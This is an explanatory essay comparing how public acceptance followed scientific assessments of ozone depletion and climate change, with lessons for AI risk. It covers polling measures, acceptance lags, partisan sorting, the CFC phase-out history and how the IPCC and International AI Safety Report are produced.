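# From scientific risk assessment to public acceptance: ozone, climate change and AI

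## What acceptance of a risk means and how its delay is measured

A scientific assessment is a formal review in which a panel of experts judges what existing research shows about a policy question. Governments commission these reviews when a danger is hard for laypeople to see and costly to reduce, and they often hope a clear finding will settle both the scientific and the public argument. Public agreement can follow within a few years or take decades. In other cases, supporters of one party accept the finding while supporters of another reject it. This now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because one argument for slowing its development is that the public needs time to reach a shared view of the risks before opinion divides by party. Most of the evidence on how such views form comes from two older dangers, ozone depletion and climate change.

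### The three dangers

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are industrial gases that manufacturers once put into spray cans and refrigerators. Air currents carry them up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet radiation breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine helps destroy ozone, the gas that shields life on the ground from harmful solar radiation. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published this hypothesis in 1974, and governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Countries have so far phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty, but the ozone layer is recovering slowly. In 2026 the Antarctic ozone hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA (2026), the US oceans and atmosphere agency, attributed to unusual weather. Its scientists still expect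 the layer to recover later this century. The treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel reviews the research every four years, and the 2022 edition was the tenth, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). The executive summary of the next edition has been published, and the full text is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

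Carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases trap heat, and people add to them mainly by burning coal, oil and gas. The sociologist Grundmann points out in *Ozone and climate governance* (2018) that scientists have studied this effect since the 19th century, far longer than they have studied CFCs. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies set up in 1988 to assess the research, concluded in 2023 that human activities have "unequivocally caused global warming".

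General-purpose AI means models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text or computer code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts its risks into malicious use (scams, cyberattacks, help with biological weapons), malfunctions (from unreliability to loss of human control) and systemic risks (such as effects on jobs and on people's autonomy). Some of these harms are already documented, while others are uncertain and could be severe. The report is the closest AI equivalent of an IPCC assessment. An independent team writes it with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations.

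### Six things a survey can measure

Pollsters measure at least six different things under the heading of "acceptance", and a person can easily have one without the next. US climate polls from 2026 give an example of each.

*Awareness* means having heard of the danger. For *Climate Change in the American Mind*, a survey that Yale and George Mason universities run about twice a year, Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues (2026) asked 1,068 adults how often they hear about global warming in the media. Of these, 39% said at least once a month and 11% said never.

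*Belief* is thinking that the risk is real. In the same survey, the researchers defined global warming as a rise in the world's average temperature over the past 150 years that may continue and may change the climate, then asked whether people thought it was happening. Of the respondents, 68% said yes, 16% said no and 16% did not know. When the researchers asked the undecided for a best guess, the share saying yes rose to 78%. On the separate question of cause, only 59% thought the warming was mostly human-caused.

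*Concern* means worry about a risk. In March, Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* (2026) reported that 44% of adults worried "a great deal" about global warming and another 22% worried "a fair amount". People who believe global warming is happening do not necessarily worry about it. Although 61% thought its effects had already begun, only 45% expected it to threaten their own way of life within their lifetime.

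*Salience* is how high the danger ranks among everything on people's minds. Each month Gallup (2026) asks "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and lets people answer in their own words. In the March poll, the same one in which 44% worried a great deal, fewer than 0.5% named the environment, pollution or climate change. The result depends heavily on the format of the question. In Pew Research Center's *How views of the problems facing the nation have shifted over time* (2026), 39% of adults called climate change "a very big problem", but they were rating problems from a list, which reminds people of things they would not have brought up themselves.

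*Perceived expert agreement* is the extent to which people think scientists agree. Leiserowitz and colleagues found that 54% of Americans believe most scientists think global warming is happening, and 25% believe there is a lot of disagreement among scientists. Studies of scientists have found between 90% and 100% agreement that humans are causing global warming.

*Support for policy* means wanting something done about a risk. *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reported a Pew survey in which 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans said the federal government should be doing more to check global warming. Nearly half of right-leaning respondents under 30 said the country was doing too little, compared with 21% of Republicans over 50.

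### The acceptance lag

The acceptance lag is the time between a stated scientific milestone and the date when a stated share of the public accepts the finding:

*lag = date when acceptance reaches the threshold − date of the milestone*

The subtraction is trivial. The trouble is that somebody has to choose both dates. Suppose that a chemist publishes the first warning about a food additive in 1975, and that an expert panel confirms the danger in 1990. Pollsters ask every five years whether people think the additive is harmful, with these (invented) results:

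| Year | 1985 | 1990 | 1995 | 2000 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think it harmful | 22% | 35% | 46% | 53% | 58% | 55% | 61% | 67% |

If acceptance means 50% of the public, it arrives in 2000. If it means 65%, it arrives in 2020. The lag then comes out as follows:

| Clock starts at | Threshold 50% | Threshold 65% |
|---|---|---|
| First warning (1975) | 25 years | 45 years |
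| Panel's finding (1990) | 10 years | 30 years |

The same public's answers to the same question therefore give a delay of either ten years or forty-five, depending on the starting date and the share of people who must agree. Someone who wants to show that people respond promptly to science can count from the panel to a bare majority, but an earlier start and a larger majority are equally defensible and support the opposite conclusion.

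Because of the dip in 2010, a threshold of 57% gives two possible dates for acceptance. The public first accepts the finding in 2005 but accepts it for good only in 2015, so a careful study has to state which date it counts. Real polling results can dip too. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who attribute warming to human activities was down to 50% in 2010, reached 68% in 2017, and has been at 60% or more since 2016.

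Wording can also determine whether a threshold has been crossed. Three polls in the spring of 2026 asked Americans about the cause of global warming. Pew found that 48% blamed human activity, Leiserowitz and colleagues, in the Yale and George Mason survey, found 59%, and Gallup found 64%. All but Pew's result meet a 50% threshold for acceptance, but only Gallup's meets a 60% threshold. The answer options probably explain much of the spread. Gallup contrasts human pollution with natural changes, and almost everyone picks one. The Yale and George Mason pollsters told people to assume that warming is happening, yet 7% still answered that it is not, according to Branch's (2026) summary for the National Center for Science Education. In Pew's poll, 12% saw no evidence of warming, and a further 40% gave some answer other than human activity. Lags computed from different pollsters' series should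 therefore not be treated as comparable.

If the public has not yet reached the threshold for acceptance, researchers can give only a minimum for the lag. The lag can also be negative if people accept a danger before experts agree on it, as seems to have happened in parts of the ozone story. For AI, at least for its gravest risks, the lag has no agreed start date because experts have not agreed on a finding for the public to accept. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records that some experts thought such risks were decades away, while others expected severe dangers to public safety within a few years. It would be better to measure the lag for a narrower claim, such as that criminals use AI for scams and fraud. That claim is well documented, and a researcher could reasonably measure from the first assessment to state it.

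### The partisan gap, sorting and hardening

A national percentage doesn't show how acceptance of a risk differs between parties. The partisan gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of two parties' supporters who accept the risk. For example, suppose two countries each have two parties of equal size and no independents. In the first, 60% of each party accepts a risk. In the second, 90% of one party and 30% of the other accept it. Both countries have a national majority of 60%, and if they reached it in the same year they have the same acceptance lag, but the partisan gap is zero in the first and 60 points in the second. A politician in the first country can act on the risk with majority support in both parties, but in the second, one party's leaders would be defying most of their own voters.

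The United States has moved from something like the first country towards the second. In Gallup's 2001 poll, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans attributed warming to human activities, a gap of 20 points. By 2026 the figures were 90% and 28%, a gap of 62 points. Republicans as a group were therefore above a 50% threshold in 2001 but later fell below it, which a single figure for the national lag cannot show.

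Partisan sorting is the process by which views on a question come to line up with party. It can happen when people change their minds about the risk to match their party, as many may do, but it can also happen when people change parties. If the 60/60 country has 100 people in each party, and 30 believers move from the second party to the first while 30 doubters move the other way, the first party ends up with 90 believers and the second with 30, although nobody has changed their mind about the risk.

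Hardening is the state in which a partisan gap persists and people's answers no longer respond much to new evidence. The definition has two parts, and a wide gap satisfies neither of them by itself. Testing for it takes repeated interviews with the same people. A researcher could recruit 1,000 supporters of each party and record how likely they think the risk is to be real. A random half of each party would then read a summary of a new assessment, and the researcher would interview everyone again a month later and a year later. Each person stays in the party he or she named at the start, so that party-switching cannot pass for a change of belief. Two results matter:

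- how wide the gap is at each interview;
- how much further the readers moved than the non-readers, in each party.

Suppose the gap is 60 points at the start and 59 a year later. If reading the summary shifted acceptance by only a point or so in both parties, opinion looks hardened, whereas a 12-point shift in the doubting party would mean opinion is divided but still open. Because the definition includes the words "no longer", the researcher also needs an earlier round of the same test in which answers did move. A simple comparison of two groups of 500 has a sampling error of about six points either way, enough to hide a real effect of three points. Asking the same people twice narrows that margin if their answers are fairly steady.

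Most of the famous opinion series cannot serve as such a test because they interview different people each time. A steady 60% may mean that nobody changed their mind or that thousands did so in opposite directions. From 2008 to 2018, no member of the survey panel took part in *Climate Change in the American Mind* more than once. The organisers have since allowed repeat participation, and 298 of the 1,068 respondents in April 2026 had answered an earlier round. This allows some tracking of individuals, but the sample is small once split by party.

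### How far evidence ought to move a belief

Suppose someone reads the new assessment and does not budge. That may be stubbornness, or it may be perfectly good reasoning, and Bayes' rule gives a way to tell what good reasoning would require. In its odds form the rule is:

*new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio*

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a 20% belief means odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

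In the food additive example again, Anna gives odds of 1 to 4 that the additive is harmful. A panel then announces that it is. Anna thinks the panel would announce this 80% of the time if the additive were harmful and 20% of the time if it were safe, so the likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4. Her new odds are 4 to 4, and her belief rises from 20% to 50%. Ben also starts at 20%, but he thinks the panel would have announced a danger whether or not there was one. His likelihood ratio is 1, so he stays at 20%. Both have followed the rule correctly, but they have different opinions of the panel. A hardening test that doesn't measure trust in the panel will count Ben as closed-minded when he may only be suspicious of the panel.

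### The simple model from knowledge to policy

Most hopes for scientific assessments rest on a simple model in which research improves knowledge, an assessment states it, the public accepts it, and policy follows. Grundmann discusses a shorter version, which scholars call the linear model, in which knowledge leads naturally to political action. He writes that this idea persists even though many studies have criticised it.

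Grundmann's own objection is that if knowledge drove policy, governments would have responded faster to climate change, the better-studied danger. Instead, they acted swiftly on ozone, where the science developed late, while decades of research on carbon dioxide have not yet brought warming under control. Defenders of the model answer that ozone scientists presented a united position through joint assessments that marginalized doubters. Grundmann replies that the report with perhaps the most important evidence of long-term ozone loss came out in 1988, a year after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol. He gives more weight to costs. Five chemical firms in four countries dominated CFC production and cheap substitutes were becoming available, whereas nearly all economic activity produces greenhouse gases.

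The comparison is good evidence against the claim that knowledge is enough. It is weaker evidence that assessments make no difference, because the two cases differ in cost, in the number of countries involved and in the kind of solution available, and nobody can rerun the ozone negotiations without the scientists. It also leaves the middle of the longer model largely untested, because Grundmann is mainly concerned with what moves governments. The case for an AI slowdown depends on a separate question, whether assessments change what ordinary people believe. Extra years would help a shared understanding form only if something during those years, whether assessments or anything else, brought people's views closer together.

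## The ozone case, where people and governments acted before scientists agreed

Americans began to give up CFC spray cans within about a year of the first scientific warning, before the National Academy of Sciences had reviewed it. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol while scientists still disagreed about why ozone was thinning over Antarctica. This is nearly the reverse of the simple model in which scientists agree first and policy follows.

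### The spray-can years, 1974 to 1978

Molina and Rowland published their hypothesis in *Nature* in June 1974, based on laboratory chemistry and computer projections. Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone. The two chemists then held a press conference with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, and warned that a 10% loss of ozone could cause 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. They called for a boycott and a ban of hair sprays, deodorants and pesticides that used CFCs, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), a history by people who helped to phase the gases out. In November the council asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to ban sprays containing CFCs at once, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers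 Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975) recorded.

The scientist James Lovelock, an early opponent of regulation, gave Rowland most of the credit for the public reaction. "He went to every little town and every little community," Lovelock told Grundmann in an interview quoted in *The role of expertise in governance processes*. Lovelock thought this was no way to do science, but that the public would probably never have taken the problem seriously without it.

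DuPont, the largest CFC producer, responded with a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* on 30 June 1975. The company promised to stop making the gases if "reputable evidence" showed that they caused a health hazard, but insisted that nothing was settled. The industry had already split. Johnson Wax, the country's fifth-largest maker of aerosol sprays, had announced two weeks earlier that it was dropping CFCs, and Oregon became the first state to ban them in sprays that month, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. Johnson Wax advertised the change on its labels. It also saved millions of dollars because propane and isobutane, two of the cheapest gases, worked well as replacements, according to SC Johnson's *Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols*.

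Worldwide CFC use had been growing by about 10% a year, but it fell by about 15% from 1974 to 1975, which Resources' *Aerosol Sprays* attributed to bad publicity. The entire drop was in the United States. Since Americans accounted for about half of world use, their own use must have fallen by roughly 30%. A recession at the time also hit Europe and Japan, but use outside the United States did not fall.

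The National Academy of Sciences published its report in September 1976. Its committee estimated that the world would eventually lose about 7% of its ozone if people kept releasing CFCs at the 1973 rate, with a plausible range of 2% to 20%. Past releases had probably destroyed about 0.5% already, a loss too small to detect because ozone levels naturally vary by as much as 5% either way. The committee thought that some restrictions would almost certainly become necessary, but it saw little harm in waiting two years for better measurements. It calculated that halving CFC use in 1979 instead of 1977 would change the ozone loss at any later date by no more than one-sixth of 1%.

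Federal agencies did not wait and began to announce plans for a phase-out within a month. In May 1977, three of them proposed a joint timetable. The CPSC explained that they were acting in response to the Academy's report, so the assessment mattered even though they ignored its advice on timing. According to Grundmann, the Clean Air Act of 1977 likewise required "no conclusive proof" from regulators, only "a reasonable expectation" of harm.

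The ban on making CFCs for most sprays began on 15 October 1978. Shoppers might not notice any difference, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), because many manufacturers had already switched. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported that CFC releases from aerosols had gone from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977:

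*(511 − 300) ÷ 511 = 0.41*

Releases therefore fell by 41% before the ban took effect. Andersen and colleagues write that almost every American company had moved away from CFCs by then, but this is hard to reconcile with the official figures. In 1977 aerosols still released 59% as much as in 1973, and the agencies expected their ban to affect between a third and a half of the 2.4 billion cans that Americans bought each year. Shoppers' choices can't explain the whole 41% drop, because manufacturers knew from late 1976 that a ban was coming. The drop in 1975 is better evidence of a voluntary change, since in July of that year the CPSC still saw too little proof to grant the environmentalists' request.

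Few other countries followed. When a British member of parliament asked for a ban in June 1975, the minister replied that the government was conducting an appraisal (Hansard, 1975). Most of Europe kept using CFC sprays, but Andersen and colleagues point out that European manufacturers were selling CFC-free ones in the United States after the American ban.

### From Vienna to the Ozone Trends Panel, 1985 to 1988

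After the ban, scientists became less sure of the size of the danger. A second Academy report in 1979 raised the expected ozone loss to 16.5%. A third in 1982 suggested that the threat was smaller than previously thought, and some members of Congress used it to argue against further rules, according to Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*. The press had largely lost interest. The *New York Times* alone ran about 20 stories on ozone depletion in 1982, but in every other year from 1977 to 1985, ten leading newspapers together ran fewer than that. Meanwhile, other uses of CFCs grew, and world production began to rise again by several percent a year. The National Academies counted this growth among the main reasons interest in regulation revived.

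In March 1985, 34 countries agreed on the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. They promised to cooperate on research and monitoring, but accepted no limits on CFCs. President Ronald Reagan, a Republican, asked the Senate to ratify it that September (Reagan Library, *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, 1985). The first joint international assessment, which two UN bodies sponsored, also dates from 1985.

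In May 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above Antarctica had dropped steeply every spring since at least 1981. Andersen and colleagues recount that several Antarctic stations had already measured a loss of about 20% in 1981 but did not publish it, and that Japanese scientists published the first report without realising its importance. The British team blamed CFCs but had no proof. Grundmann notes that no model had predicted anything like the drop, and scientists needed more than two years to explain it. Before the discovery, people had expected to lose perhaps 10% or 20% of the ozone layer over a century. Rowland said in December 1986 that the Antarctic loss had turned a computer hypothesis into "a current reality". NASA's maps showed the depleted area as a circle around the South Pole. It became known as the "ozone hole", and press attention rose sharply.

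On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first put only modest limits on CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals. The ozone hole was officially not a topic at the talks, though Grundmann thinks it influenced them. The Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported the following year. Its members agreed that ozone was declining worldwide but still did not agree on the causes, as Grundmann points out in his comparison of ozone and climate.

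### How worried the public was

There is little polling on ozone from these years. For the 1970s, people's purchases are better evidence of their concern than their answers to interviewers. Pollsters seem to have given the subject little thought in the mid-1980s. EPA (1987) published a ranking of 15 environmental risks by public concern, based on Roper Organization polls from 1984 to 1986. The ozone layer is not on the list, although the agency's own experts put ozone depletion in their top group of risks.

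Dialogue Earth reports that in a US poll from the winter of 1987–88, just after the Montreal meeting, ozone depletion ranked fourteenth of 28 environmental problems. Fewer than half of Americans expressed "serious concern" about it. Gallup started asking about damage to the ozone layer in May 1989. The table gives the percentage of Americans who worried "a great deal" about this and about global warming.

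| | 1989 | 1990 | 1991 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | 51 | 43 | 49 | 33 | 44 | 49 |
| Global warming | 35 | 30 | 35 | 24 | 34 | 40 |

Americans worried more about ozone than about warming in every poll, but worry about the two rose and fell together. Much of the change therefore probably reflects how worried they were about the environment in general. Gallup links the high figures of 1989 partly to the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill that March.

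These polls measure concern, so they can't give a lag for belief. They do allow a rough one for concern. If acceptance means that half the public worries a great deal, Americans reached it in 1989. A researcher who prefers behaviour to opinion could instead take 1975, when American use of CFCs fell by about 30%. The clock can start with Molina and Rowland's hypothesis or with the first expert agreement that ozone was declining worldwide:

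| Clock starts at | CFC use drops (1975) | Half worry a great deal (1989) |
|---|---|---|
| Molina and Rowland (1974) | 1 year | 15 years |
| Ozone Trends Panel (1988) | −13 years | 1 year |

The minus sign means that many consumers and companies acted 13 years before the panel reported. All of these numbers are uncertain. A 30% fall in use does not prove that most people had accepted the danger, and some of the fall came from companies' decisions. Gallup's 51% is within sampling error of 50%, and the figure was below 50% a year later and again in 2000. Half the public may also have been very worried before Gallup first asked, but probably not much earlier, given the poll from the winter of 1987–88.

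The argument for slowing AI depends on people reaching a shared understanding if they are given time. The public had from 1977 to 1985 to think about ozone but heard very little about it, and the few polls give no sign that concern grew. Both bursts of public attention followed alarming news.

### Whether scientific agreement produced the treaty

The official account of Montreal credits the scientists' united position. Grundmann traces this account to Richard Benedick, who negotiated for the United States; Mostafa Tolba, who headed the UN Environment Programme; and the political scientist Peter Haas. In his testimony to a Senate committee, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005) used the subtitle "Science Serving Public Policy". Lee Thomas, who ran the EPA during the negotiations, gave a similar account in an interview in the agency's journal two months after the signing. He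 said that scientists from around the world had reached a broad consensus on the risks, and that governments had then based their decisions on it.

In *Ozone and climate*, Grundmann (2006) holds that governments acted on ozone while the science was still uncertain. Grundmann emphasizes pressure from leading countries and a general expectation that something would happen. Karen Litfin's *Ozone Discourses* (1994), on which Grundmann draws, also stresses how much remained unsettled.

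The two sides partly mean different things by consensus. Thomas meant agreement on a risk, namely that chlorine from CFCs could destroy ozone and that models predicted losses if emissions kept growing. Grundmann means agreement on what had already happened and why. By 1987 scientists had a good deal of agreement on the risk but little on what had already happened or why, so governments acted on a shared forecast.

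The spray-can ban is harder to reconcile with the official account. The Academy had confirmed the hypothesis, but its estimates of ozone loss ranged from 2% to 20%, nobody had observed any loss, and its experts had said that waiting would do little harm. Uncertainty that wide could support either side. The atmospheric scientist Ralph Cicerone told Congress that if the models were wrong by a factor of two, the problem might be half as big as predicted or twice as big. Industry concluded that regulators should wait for proof, its critics concluded that they should act as a precaution, and the chemistry could not resolve the disagreement. The 1978 ban suggests that governments do not need settled science before they act.

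### Producers, substitutes and changed interests

Dialogue Earth argues that technology mattered more than science or public opinion, and that regulation became possible because DuPont, the biggest CFC producer, could make money from it. DuPont identified a replacement for its main CFC product in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. Around the time of the Montreal Protocol it applied for more than 20 further patents on alternatives, and in 1988 the head of its CFC division spoke of "a billion-pound market". Maxwell (1997) uses the phrase "the green and the greedy" to describe the resulting alliance between environmentalists and DuPont.

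Cheap substitutes made the spray-can ban easy in the United States, but they don't explain why the move away from CFCs began when it did. The agencies estimated that CFC-free products sold for 8 to 19 cents less, which would save consumers between $58 million and $240 million a year. But roll-ons, pump sprays and cheap propellant gases had been around before 1974, and few companies had dropped CFCs for them until the warning gave customers a reason to care. Europeans had the same alternatives and mostly kept using CFCs.

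DuPont's change of position in 1986 is also hard to explain. The company had known of a replacement for ten years while it opposed controls. Grundmann suggests that its 1975 advertisement had committed it to respect "reputable evidence", and that the ozone hole was such evidence. But European producers also knew about the hole and kept resisting controls. The British company ICI remained sceptical even after the treaty, according to Andersen and colleagues. One difference was that American firms had already lost their spray-can business at home and complained that European rivals had not. An international treaty would put everyone under the same rules. Neither the ozone hole nor this commercial interest seems enough to explain DuPont's change without the other.

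A team of experts that the EPA assembled in 1987 estimated that replacements for CFCs in uses such as refrigeration would cost three to five times as much to make as CFCs. At the prices of the time, that meant roughly $4 to $9 a kilogram, a small part of the price of a refrigerator. In a passage that Dialogue Earth quotes, Litfin compared the situation to the chicken and the egg, because companies would not develop substitutes without the threat of regulation, and many people thought regulation impossible without the promise of substitutes.

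Grundmann contrasts ozone with climate change using terms that the planning scholars Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber introduced in 1973. A "tame" problem has a clear solution, and everyone can tell when they have reached it, while a "wicked" problem has no agreed test of success and people can only manage it. Ozone was tame because governments had two options, to wait or to regulate a few chemicals, and could judge success by the amount of chlorine in the atmosphere. On climate change, governments disagree about the target as well as about nuclear power, carbon taxes and much else.

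The distinction is useful but easier to draw in hindsight. From 1976 to 1988 the refrigeration industry said that alternatives were unsafe or did not exist and that regulation would bring economic disaster. Ozone would not have looked tame to anyone who believed this. Grundmann also accepts that governments could break up climate change into smaller, tamer problems, such as emissions from cement or steel. So how tame a problem is depends partly on what governments and companies have already done about it.

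### A danger people could picture

The public may have responded partly because the danger was easy to imagine. In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000), the sociologist Sheldon Ungar assumes that most people know little science and asks why the ozone hole nevertheless caught on when climate change did not. He gives two reasons, neither of which applied to climate change. First, the ozone threat fitted what he calls "bridging metaphors", simple images from popular culture that carry a scientific idea to people who don't know the science. Anyone could understand the image of a shield with a hole that lets in harmful rays. Second, ozone became a "hot crisis", meaning that people felt an immediate and concrete risk in their daily lives, above all from skin cancer.

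Greater news coverage of ozone does not explain the difference. *The key role of causal explanation in the climate change issue* (Pongiglione, 2012) cites Ungar's finding that climate change received twice as many stories as ozone on the evening news of the three big US television networks, and equal coverage in the *New York Times*.

The ozone hole can explain only part of the public response, because Americans were already abandoning spray cans ten years before anyone had heard of it. Until 1985 people spoke of a "thinning" ozone layer, and a slow thinning over a century is not much of a hot crisis. But in 1975 Americans did face the threat of skin cancer, and they could easily do without spray cans. Meira Cartea (2016), in *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change*, thinks the focus on sprays was a success for environmentalists, possibly an accidental one, because it connected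 a global danger with an everyday item.

People did not need to understand the danger to accept it. Meira Cartea collected Spanish surveys that asked whether climate change is a consequence of the hole in the ozone layer. It is not, but 59% of Spaniards thought the statement completely or probably true in 2000, and 71.1% did in 2013. Researchers have found the same belief in every society they have studied. According to Meira Cartea, people already had the hole in mind when they first heard about climate change, and they used the old picture to make sense of the new problem. Many Spaniards also name cancer as the main health threat from a warmer climate.

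These surveys were taken long after the Montreal Protocol, and when people are asked whether they agree with a statement, some tend to say yes without much thought. Even so, if the public had really understood the ozone problem, so many people would be unlikely to make this mistake.

Pongiglione argues the opposite, that people acted because they did understand, at least in outline. In a British study of 1,701 pupils aged 11 to 16, 80% knew that CFCs damaged the ozone layer. Among the oldest, 90% knew that a thinner layer meant more ultraviolet radiation and a higher risk of skin cancer. Swedish high-school students were confused about what ozone was but understood that a barrier was getting thinner. Pongiglione also points to the rapid drop in CFC consumption from 1986 to 1991, though the treaty and industry's own plans could explain that drop even if the public had understood nothing.

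The two sets of findings are compatible. People learned that spray cans damaged the ozone layer and that this let more of the sun's harmful rays reach their skin, but they got much of the rest wrong. They still understood enough to know what to stop buying. It may have helped that this was so easy to do.

### Why ozone did not divide voters

Ozone depletion had sceptics in Congress too. After Republicans won control of the House of Representatives, two of their members, Tom DeLay and John Doolittle, introduced bills in 1995 to repeal or delay the US phase-out of CFCs. A subcommittee invited testimony from scientists who doubted the danger, but the bills failed. Outside Congress, some sceptics claimed that chemical companies had invented the theory to sell replacements for products whose patents were running out.

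Andersen and colleagues think such people had little effect because the most trusted scientists wrote clear reports for governments and companies. That can't be the whole reason, since climate scientists have done the same for decades. The position of party leaders is a more likely explanation. *A Cooling Climate for Change* (Guber, 2013) applies to the environment the political scientist John Zaller's theory that the public tends to divide along party lines when leaders do, and that its response has little to do with ideology when leaders agree. Reagan's administration had negotiated the ozone treaty, so Republicans who attacked it in 1995 were attacking the work of their party's most admired president.

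They were also late. The phase-out took effect at the start of 1996, and by then the big manufacturers had invested in replacements and had no reason to pay for a campaign to save the old product. Soon afterwards, climate change gave conservative commentators a bigger target. Gallup dates much of their criticism of climate science and policy to 1997, the year of the Kyoto Protocol, which required rich countries to cut greenhouse gases. Without a controlled comparison, nobody can say which of these reasons mattered most, but they all suggest that for most of the time ozone was in the news, Republican voters heard no sustained message from their leaders to doubt the problem.

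Direct evidence that voters stayed united on ozone is limited, because Gallup's published ozone figures do not separate Democrats from Republicans. Guber compared party supporters' worry about six other environmental problems, including air pollution, tropical rainforests and global warming, and found almost no difference in 1990. On a scale from 0 to 18, a liberal Democrat was about one point more worried than an otherwise similar conservative Republican. The gap grew to about two points in 2000 and four and a half in 2010. It was widest on global warming but also grew on the other five problems. Party supporters may well have diverged on ozone too, some years after the treaty had largely achieved its purpose.

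## How ozone, climate and AI assessments are produced

The Montreal Protocol requires its member governments to review their controls at least every four years in the light of current science, technology and economics. Governments have therefore had a regular need for ozone scientists' assessments since 1987. Climate change and AI now have regular assessments too, but governments' power over who writes the assessments and what they contain varies greatly between fields.

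| | Ozone panel | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissions it | Parties to the Montreal Protocol | Member governments | UK government, after the Bletchley summit | UN General Assembly |
| Who picks the authors | Co-chairs, whom the parties appoint | An elected bureau, mostly from governments' nominees | Yoshua Bengio, the chair, leads an independent team | The Secretary-General proposes the members and the Assembly appoints them |
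| Who reviews drafts | Outside scientists | Outside experts, then experts and governments | Outside experts, countries' nominees, companies, civil society | The members, who may consult outsiders informally |
| Do governments approve the text? | No | Yes, the summary, line by line | No | No |
| How often it appears | Every 4 years | Every 6 to 7 years | About once a year, with updates | Once a year, with briefs |
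| Main readers | Treaty negotiators | Governments, climate negotiators | Policymakers | All UN member states |

The ozone panel has the simplest procedure. The parties give the co-chairs a list of questions, and the co-chairs recruit the authors. After the outside review, authors and reviewers meet for about a week in the Swiss village of Les Diablerets and settle the executive summary among themselves. The assessment's main readers are officials who decide what to do about particular chemicals, but the panel also publishes a question-and-answer booklet for the public.

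### Line-by-line approval at the IPCC

The IPCC's 195 member governments agree on the outline of each report. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists selects among them. The authors have to answer every comment on their drafts. For the 2021 report on the physical science, 234 authors received 78,007 comments, or about 333 per author.

Few politicians will read a report of a thousand pages or more, so the summary for policymakers matters most. Government delegates approve it in a session that lasts a week or longer. The session on the 2023 synthesis report, in Interlaken, Switzerland, finished two days late. Delegates go through the text one sentence at a time, and any delegation can object or propose other wording. The scientists who wrote the chapters attend and can reject wording that their chapters do not support. Small groups work out compromises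 on disputed passages. The chair moves on when nobody objects any longer, and a government that still disagrees can ask for its view to be recorded. The governments then accept the full report as a whole, without debating individual sentences.

Delegates can spend hours debating a single adjective. In Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected to a draft summary that called the human influence on the climate "appreciable", and the session settled on "discernible". In Berlin in 2014, governments removed charts that showed emissions by countries' income group. The economist Robert Stavins, who had helped to lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that delegates had cut text that did not suit their negotiating positions. The full report kept the material that was cut from the summary.

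These rules let scientists block false sentences but not require that true ones be included, so approval is more likely to cause omissions from the summary than errors. Approval also makes it awkward for a government to dispute findings that its own delegates have accepted word by word. Oweke, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations who once negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political.

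### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit and agreed to support a shared scientific report on advanced AI. The UK government commissioned it and placed the secretariat in what is now its AI Security Institute, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the report. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Two shorter "key updates" followed in autumn 2025, the second on 25 November (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Second key update*, 2025). The second full edition came out in February 2026.

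More than 30 people write the report. Specialists read early drafts, and a full draft then goes to senior researchers, an advisory panel nominated by countries, civil society groups and industry. The industry reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the companies comment on an assessment of their own products. Reviewers have no veto, because the writers use comments "where appropriate" and have full discretion over the content. Like the IPCC, the writers describe policy options without recommending any.

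For the January 2025 edition, 30 countries nominated members of the advisory panel, including the United States, which sent a Commerce Department official. The 2026 edition has nominees from the same countries except the United States, 29 in all. Many of the writers still work at American universities and institutes, so its absence probably made little difference to the science. It may matter more for acceptance, because the country with most of the leading AI companies now has no official connection to the findings.

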